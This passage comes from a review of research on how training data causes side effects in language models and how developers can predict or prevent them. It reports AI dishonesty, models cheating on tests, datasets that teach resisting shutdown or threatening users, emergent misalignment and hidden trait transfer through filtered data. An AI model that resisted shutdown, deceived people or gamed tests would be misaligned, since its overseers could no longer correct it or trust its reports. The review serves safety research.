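The reason is that this kind of training compares each answer's score with its group's average. If four answers all score 1, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a bonus of 8 raises one score to 9, the average becomes 3 and the differences are +6, −2, −2 and −2. The bonus creates large gradients, so a method can find the right steps just by detecting that some training took place. Among the early steps that did change the model, every method was within about 0.03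 of chance.

Scoring individual rollouts was no more reliable. The average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, a measure of how fluent the text is to the model, predicted which rollouts contained the planted word at least as well as any gradient method. After correcting for log-probability, one method scored 0.624 (0.5 is chance) on one set of rollouts from a checkpoint, but only 0.526 on a new set from the same checkpoint.

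One result did hold in all three runs. The gradient of the planted word alone pointed in the same general direction as a target taken from real responses that contained the word. It did not match a target made by putting the word at the start of an artificial reply. Averaging over whole texts seems to obscure the few tokens that matter, as with the invented facts in the previous section.

The model was small and its habit was artificial, but a behaviour with one concentrated cause should be easier to trace than most. The study's training logs also did not contain the text of the original rollouts, so the tests on individual rollouts had to use newly generated ones. Developers can avoid this problem by logging the text.

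### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures too often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI had its own training records when it investigated, and it compared the scores of rollouts instead of their gradients.

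The first clue came from comparing prompts. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses. This comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training, and people who choose the Nerdy personality may also ask about different things.

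OpenAI then compared the rewards for rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for rollouts of the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs that mentioned these creatures. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested whether the word itself or the playfulness raised the reward by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answer and scoring it again.

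The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI also had to explain why goblins appeared without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. It also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which one model's rewarded outputs become training data for the next. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, which is consistent with this explanation.

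OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding product. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the personality. This drop is evidence about the effect of the personality's prompt, because removing the personality from ChatGPT did not change what the model had already learned.

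The evidence that the reward originally caused the habit is good but circumstantial. OpenAI published the shares of traffic, the result of the reward audit and part of the Nerdy system prompt. It didn't describe a training run that differed only in the reward, or release the reward model, the rollouts or the fine-tuning examples. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis or tell how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the later reuse of outputs.

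### Dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has published much less about a more serious case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains why that model behaved differently from Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.7 had received training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic says it found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed the training for Opus 4.8.

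Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct in the test, but it earned less than Opus 4.7. Starting with $500, it finished with $2,992 at the "Max" effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and $5,787 at "High", compared with $7,971. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's explanation, but the two models may differ in many other ways. The same objection applies to the improvements in honesty that the system card reports elsewhere, such as a tenfold reduction in overconfidence on one evaluation. A stronger test would be to train one model with and without the business data, changing nothing else, and measure honesty and profit.

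Anthropic may have run such a test, since it says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment. But its account of the discovery gives no method, no examples of the training tasks and no estimate of how much dishonesty they caused. It also doesn't separate the business training from the training against adversarial agents. Other developers could take the case as a warning about this kind of training, but they would not learn which part to avoid. Anthropic says it is now working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest.

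## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training on it

Anthropic identified the cause of Opus 4.7's dishonesty only after training the model. Predicting what a dataset will teach is hard when it affects behaviour on subjects the data don't cover.

### Insecure code and outdated bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The dataset had 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The trained models praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

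Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. The effect also largely disappeared when the prompts asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course. What the model learns therefore depends on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself. Inoculation prompting uses this to prevent side effects.

Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports has similar effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found these effects in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even when they trained only a single LoRA adapter of the smallest possible size. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered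 its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Measured rates of misalignment depend on the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers give quite different rates under another judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The difference between insecure code and the secure code used as a control can also disappear with a different model and test. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each kind of code. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 45.4% with insecure code and to 47.85% with secure code.

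In a second paper from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to use outdated names for birds. The models then behaved in other conversations as if they were living in the nineteenth century. A filter for harmful content would not catch this data, because old bird names are harmless.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that data can pass on a trait without mentioning it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a version of the experiment:

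1. Give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher generate number sequences, and remove any output that refers to the trait.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. Ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, and count how often it expresses the trait.

After training on only numbers, the student names the teacher's favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment this way. In a related experiment by Wang and colleagues, people and language models filtered the training examples to remove anything connected with Ronald Reagan. Qwen3-14B named him as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before training on 8,747 of the filtered examples and 98.4% of the time afterwards.

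Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer by the starting parameters that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the shared parameters be θ₀ and the teacher's be θ₀ + u, where u is a small change. If J contains the rates at which the model's outputs on some input change with its parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Ju. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one training step to match those outputs (with squared error and learning rate η) moves by

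Δθ = η JᵀJu

The amount of this movement in the teacher's direction is

u · Δθ = η |Ju|²

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input was. With two parameters, J = (2, 1), u = (1, 0) and η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.4, 0.2), so most of its movement is along u even though it copied only one number.

If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also assumes identical starting points. The argument covers a single small step and doesn't establish how strong the effect will be.

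Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting parameters, so shared initialisation looked like a requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found weak transfer without it. They fine-tuned small base models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted the students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control student did:

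| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

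The medians exclude students that did not beat every control, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A shared base model remains the main warning sign for developers.

The results may fit an exception that *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) allows. The paper argues that teacher and student must share the internal structures that link a bias to a pattern in the numbers. Shared initialisation would provide these structures, and pretraining on similar data might too.

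Tang and colleagues found stronger transfer between different models when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a method developers often use to train a small model to imitate a larger one. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where the text mentions no animals. When the experiment used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss almost eliminated transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of this transfer is therefore easier to explain than transfer through numbers.

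Different models seem to learn the trait from different features of the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but the OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that the trait depends mostly on a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

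Even someone who knew the teacher's system prompt might test for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. A student that often says "owl" may also have learned only to think of owls, not to like them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the usual experiments can't distinguish the two, because their teachers always favour the animal.

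### Three explanations and what they predict

Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation for such side effects, and each suggests a different way to predict them.

| Explanation | What to examine in a new dataset | Where a side effect should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Training selects a persona | What sort of character would write these responses | Wherever that character would behave differently |
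| Models generalise from the data in the ordinary way | The subject and format of the prompts | Mainly on prompts that the model represents as similar to the training prompts |
| Behaviours share directions in the model's internal state | Whether training moves the model along such a direction | Wherever that direction matters, whichever data caused the movement |

The persona explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely. It accounts well for the security-course control, because a helpful teacher and a saboteur might write the same code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation with interventions on a small set of directions in the original model that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and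 adding them to the original model produced it. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made the misalignment worse, as expected if consistent bad behaviour is evidence about character.

Li, Dai and colleagues argue for ordinary generalisation. Their main evidence is that fine-tuned models are more harmful on prompts close to their training data. On 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the response averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the base models.

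The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because the team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. For the three datasets of bad advice, though not for insecure code, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful.

Their experiment on format is harder to dismiss. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. An explanation based only on the character behind the content would not obviously predict this drop.

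The distance between a question and the training prompts predicts where misalignment will appear once a dataset has caused it, but is much less useful for predicting whether the dataset will cause it at all. Requests for insecure code are probably about as far from a question about dictators whether or not they say the code is for a security course, yet only training on the version without that explanation makes the model praise dictators.

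The third explanation is geometric. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one version, in which different kinds of bad data push models towards the same direction of general misalignment, because being bad in general is a more stable solution with a lower loss than being bad only at, say, medical advice. Li, Dai and colleagues found limits to this. In OLMo, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%.

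*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that supporters of different explanations have used different models, data and training methods, so nobody has tested the explanations against one another. The explanations may also overlap, since a persona could be a direction or a set of directions. The paper reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations. This difference is evidence against a single evil persona but is consistent with several personas.

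### Reading the data

The simplest way to predict a side effect is to have a person or a language model read the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets with known effects, built at Transluce to test how well this works. Earlier studies had produced only dozens.

The datasets teach eight behaviours, including encouraging drunk driving, resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting like someone from the nineteenth century. Automated methods searched for, rewrote or selected ordinary-looking questions and answers, about 150 per dataset. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each candidate dataset and kept the dataset if the model then showed the target behaviour more often than before. Most of the search methods also favoured data whose effect a language model could not guess.

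One dataset consists of friendly help with recipes and arithmetic. A model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home". In the same answer, it then advised against driving for the next 24 hours, so training may have made the model's answers incoherent rather than reckless.

In the main test, 21 machine learning researchers made 168 predictions about 64 of the datasets. They saw ten examples from a dataset, could open the rest, and chose one of the eight behaviours. Ye and colleagues discovered afterwards that every one of the 64 caused at least one behaviour besides its target, so they counted any of these as correct:

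| | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| The target behaviour only | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The first row overstates how well both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol did. Resisting shutdown was an effect of 43 of the 64 datasets, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 67% and beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer in most of the trials where it missed the target. The second row is the fairer comparison because each behaviour was the target equally often, and the model is still well ahead there.

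The 64 datasets are not typical, which limits how far the scores generalize. The search favoured surprising data, and the team then chose equal numbers of datasets that zero, one, two or three language models had identified correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a lower effort setting, was one of those three models, so it had already failed on the quarter of the test that no model identified. Both the researchers and the model might do better on datasets not selected to be surprising.

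In another respect the test was easier than real work, because the participants knew that each dataset had an effect and could choose from a list. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four guesses for every dataset in the collection without a list. One of the guesses fully matched the target for 19% of datasets, and none matched even partly for another 19%.

The test also couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a developer's datasets have a serious side effect, and a model flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. To find the real figure, researchers would have to include ordinary datasets and let the model answer "none".

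### Comparing the data with a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait such as malice. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Hahm, Jin and colleagues used it in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), with five system prompts that ask for a trait and five that ask for a contrasting one. They sampled 500 responses for each group of prompts, discarded those that ignored the prompt, and subtracted the model's average activations for one group from those for the other to get the vector v.

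To predict what a dataset will teach, the developer averages the projection difference, the fast score for single examples described earlier, over the whole dataset. This score subtracts the value for the untrained model's own response to the same prompt, which removes the prompt's contribution. In an invented example, the responses in a collection of crime stories average 2.0 on a malice vector, and the untrained model's own stories for the same prompts average 1.9. Training on the collection should hardly make the model more malicious, because the difference is only 0.1. A dataset of business emails that averages 0.8 is a greater risk if the model's own emails average 0.1, because the difference is 0.7.

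Persona vectors seem to reflect something developers can't easily remove in later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted from OLMo 3 early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant.

The method only covers traits for which someone has made a vector. *Concept Influence* also showed, using mathematical mistakes, that the method is least reliable when the data don't resemble the trait, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

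### Injecting the data into an untrained model

Wang and colleagues add the average features of a dataset to the untrained model and observe how its answers change. For each layer, they average the model's internal state at the last token of every training example:

h = (h₁ + … + h_n)/n

While the model answers test questions, they add this average to its internal state a at the same layer:

new state = a + αh

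where α sets the strength. The share of answers that show a bias is the prediction. On Qwen3-14B this took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning.

They tested it on filtered data meant to make the model favour pandas, New York City, Reagan or the UK. A keyword search and GPT-4o, which read the data for meaning, found nothing in any of them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each as its favourite:

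| | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in three of four cases, but its forecast for Reagan did not indicate the size of the change. For New York, ordinary training data lowered the rate to 0.8%, almost the same effect as the biased data. Fine-tuning itself seems to have caused most of that drop, and adding an average to an untrained model can't reproduce it.

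The best value of α also depends on the model and the task, so Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't choose α this way, because they have no result to compare with. For Reagan, a value of 3 was enough to make the model produce nonsense.

The safety predictions were barely more accurate than assuming no change. Across four datasets, they missed the true rate of unsafe answers by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting that the rate would stay at 40.75%. The method ranked the two code datasets as the safest, but they turned out to be the least safe. As it stands, I would use the method only to decide which datasets to test first.

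### Small trial runs

A developer can also train a small model on the data and test it. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this often works. They fine-tuned five other models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on the datasets they had found with Qwen3-1.7B. The behaviour appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets. The figure was 84% for datasets that the language models had easily identified and 53% for those that all of them had missed.

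The experiment started from datasets that affect the small model, so it can't show how many datasets affect a larger model but not a small one. Missing a harmful dataset of this kind matters more to a developer than a false alarm. Subliminal traits are a likely example, since they pass much more weakly between different models. If another model wrote the training data, it would be sensible to include a trial with the base model the developer intends to train.

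A trial also needs controls. Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data raised some of the behaviours they tested above the untrained model's rate, so some of the 6,575 side effects may be common to any fine-tuning. For an expanded collection with 18 behaviours, they also fine-tuned 40 control models on random samples of ordinary data and counted an effect only if it was more than three standard deviations above the controls' average. For example, if the controls resist shutdown in 4% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a dataset would have to produce a rate above 7%.

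Even under this rule, only 66% of 540 datasets passed again when the team retrained the model. Most effects were small, and selecting datasets by a threshold favours those whose first result was stronger by chance. The retrained models also showed four unintended behaviours on average, which is a reason to test each trial model for many behaviours, not just the suspected problem.

The tests should include prompts similar to the training data. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. Afterward, the model was much less misaligned on the standard questions, but it still occasionally gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure-code data.

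A trial on only the suspicious part of a dataset may find an effect that the full mixture would dilute. Minder and colleagues, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), argue that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples.

### Behaviours that earlier training has linked

All of these methods examine a new dataset, but its effect can also depend on the model's earlier training data. Hahm and colleagues showed this with invented characters. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having friends.

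The team first trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about a character called Ducky, mixed with ordinary web text, but the models did not start behaving like Ducky. The team then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the harmless duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships fade. Models given the same fine-tuning without the documents learned only the style. Across three characters and both models, the models showed the behaviour missing from the fine-tuning data in 23% to 93% of answers.

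The link between quantum mechanics and conquest was fairly specific. After reading about an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, Qwen announced plans of conquest when further training gave it an interest in quantum mechanics. It announced such plans in at most 10% of answers when the training gave it an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead.

Links can also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training only on the duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the duck style and whisky.

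These results fit the persona explanation well, but the conditions were favourable. The documents described each pair of behaviours as an established fact, and sometimes as the mark of that character. Each rate also came from only ten questions, each answered ten times. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links form in realistic pretraining data, where two behaviours might appear together in only a few of billions of documents.

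A trial run on a different base model could miss a link of this kind, because that model may never have been trained on the documents. Prompting the model that the developer plans to train takes less computation and avoids this problem. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the model to adopt the harmless behaviour, without further fine-tuning, the linked behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. It never appeared in a model that had not been trained on the documents. Before training an assistant to be more playful, a developer could tell the current model to be playful and run the full set of safety tests on its answers.

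## Changing data or prompts to change behaviour

A developer who knows where a behaviour comes from can remove training data, relabel it, add new data, change the prompts in the training examples, or change the prompt given to the finished model. Each option can change more than the intended behaviour. For example, removing the business training that contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty may also have reduced its successor's commercial skill.

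| Change | Cost | Durability | Side effects to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove data | Scoring or filtering the data and repeating that stage of training | Good for knowledge removed before pretraining, poor if the remaining data teach the same thing | General ability, and harmless knowledge of the same subject |
| Relabel or penalise data | The same, plus tuning the strength of the penalty | Someone with the weights may be able to reverse it | Fluency, and refusals of harmless requests |
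| Add data | Writing the data and training on them, possibly only at the end | Can survive post-training | Benchmark scores, and behaviour in situations the new data don't cover |
| Change the training prompts | One sentence per example and a normal training run | Can weaken in longer training, and some prompts bring the trait back | Willingness to show the trait on request |
| Change the deployed prompt | Almost nothing | Lasts only while the prompt is there | Behaviour on unrelated tasks, and without the prompt |

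### Removing toxic documents or penalising toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to make small language models less toxic. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and averaged the gradients of many toxic completions into a single query. They then scored every training document with EK-FAC, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model from scratch.

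Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

The method failed largely because a document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and most tokens have nothing to do with toxicity. In an invented example, a news report has 2,000 tokens that each score 0.03, for a total of 60. A forum thread has ten insults, each a single token that scores 5, and 990 harmless tokens that score 0, for a total of 50. The news report ranks higher, so the developer removes it first, although it contains no insults. Removing the thread too would discard its 990 harmless tokens.

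Coalson and colleagues therefore changed the unit from documents to tokens:

1. Subtract the average gradient for non-toxic completions from the average for toxic ones, so that the influence of ordinary words largely cancels.
2. Score each training token separately and keep the top 1% as candidates.
3. Rank documents by the number of candidates they contain and the sum of those candidates' scores. Starting with the top document, select its candidates and the tokens next to them, and continue until the selection reaches 2% of the data.
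4. Retrain on all the documents with a different loss:

loss = −(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over selected tokens)

With λ = 1, training makes the selected tokens less probable, in effect relabelling them as examples of what not to write. With λ = 0, the selected tokens still serve as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

To measure toxicity, the team generated 25 completions for each test prompt and had a classifier score them. The average of the worst score per prompt fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 across four models, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. These results for Pythia-410M show how much each part of the method contributed:

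| Treatment of the training data | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| Replace documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 33.4% | 20.60 |
| Ignore the selected tokens (λ = 0) | 26% | 20.78 |
| Penalise the selected tokens (λ = 1) | 8.5% | 21.88 |

Ignoring 2% of the tokens more than halved the rate without raising perplexity, so choosing the right unit made a large difference even without a penalty. The penalty reduced the rate by another factor of three. The classifier's result shows that removing whole documents can work moderately well if the scores identify the right ones, but the classifier had an advantage because it also judged the final outputs.

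The penalty reduced fluency more in larger models. Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M, but by 19% and 29% for the two models with a billion parameters, about as much as it did when half of the documents were discarded in the first experiment. Applying the penalty later, when fine-tuning pretrained models, avoided most of this loss. It cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

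The method is also sensitive to its settings. In Pythia-410M, 9% of prompts had a toxic completion when the selection included one neighbouring token on each side, but 43% did with none and 45% with two. With λ above 1, the models repeated tokens endlessly. The improvement was only two- to threefold when measured with a different classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping.

An experiment by Coalson and colleagues suggests that their models learn toxic concepts, contrary to their own claim that the models never do. They computed a toxicity direction in the penalised model's internal state and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was writing. The model then produced toxic text for every prompt. It had apparently learned which words to avoid, and someone with access to the weights could undo that avoidance.

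Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor with a billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M, whose selections worked about as well. Even at the faster rate, scoring the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about 44,000 hours. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether the approach beats a low-compute token classifier once the compute used for attribution is included, or whether its findings apply to a different body of text.

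### Filtering unsafe examples and dangerous knowledge

Long texts cause a similar problem when attribution starts from a model's outputs. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, found that tracing long harmful answers worked poorly because most of their tokens were harmless. Instead, they used a safety classifier to flag fewer than 200 training examples, had people check them, and then searched the rest of the data for examples with similar gradients.

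The main test used 97 unsafe conversations from one source, or 65 from another, hidden among roughly 41,700 others. That is about 0.2% of the data, although the paper reports less than 0.025%. The method outperformed existing detectors at finding the unsafe examples by up to 7.5%, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. For gender bias, where the answers were short enough to trace directly, the gain was up to 44.1%.

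Models retrained without the top-ranked examples were safer, but the safety tests used only 30 and 20 held-out prompts, so one answer could change the result by 3 to 5 percentage points. In a similar test described earlier, Jiao and colleagues found that a classifier was more reliable than attribution when the harmless data included refusals, so a developer should probably try both methods.

A filter can remove text containing dangerous knowledge before pretraining, without attribution. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The filter that needed the least computation removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. For the last 50 billion tokens only, they also used a more precise version, which passed such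 documents to a small classifier and removed about half as many. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, scoring no better than chance in one format, but their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

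The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was in their prompt. Adding a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false information about the subject. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test.

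### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Filtering is less obviously suited to changing how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models imitate the AI systems they read about. They pretrained models of the same size as O'Brien and colleagues' and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to accept being shut down. One model's data contained almost no discussion of AI. Two others had an extra 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. The team generated these documents from one set of scenarios and held back another set. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

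| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even on the held-out scenarios. This may be because the added documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, whereas the filtered data contains few examples of an AI facing such a choice.

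Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that reading about dangerous AI makes models misaligned. The rise to 51% is also small, and it disappeared on the held-out scenarios. The evidence for the good examples is much stronger, although a language model wrote all the questions and each offered only two options. Models that choose well on such questions may still behave differently when carrying out a long task.

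Most of the benefit remained after post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference training). With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so tests of a base model can be misleading about how the final model will behave.

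Developers can use this method without repeating all of pretraining. The team trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such text throughout. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points with the added text. Each full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs to see how much of these differences was due to chance.

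The added text did not protect against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting works like the security-course prompts that kept models trained on insecure code mostly aligned. The developer adds a description of the unwanted trait to the training prompts, trains the model on the original answers, and leaves the description out when the model is used.

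Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction about capitals instead, the model later answered without the capitals, though still often in Spanish.

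Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it (invented figures). Training pushes the model towards the word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, and the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still learns to use them.

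Other experiments by Tan and colleagues support this explanation. A prompt with similar wording that did not mention the unwanted behaviour gave no protection. A prompt that relied on an association the model had not yet learned worked only after the team taught the model that association.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned each dataset's narrow habit, so preventing that too would require a prompt that describes it.

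Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could still learn useful skills this way. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat in general. Inoculation also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

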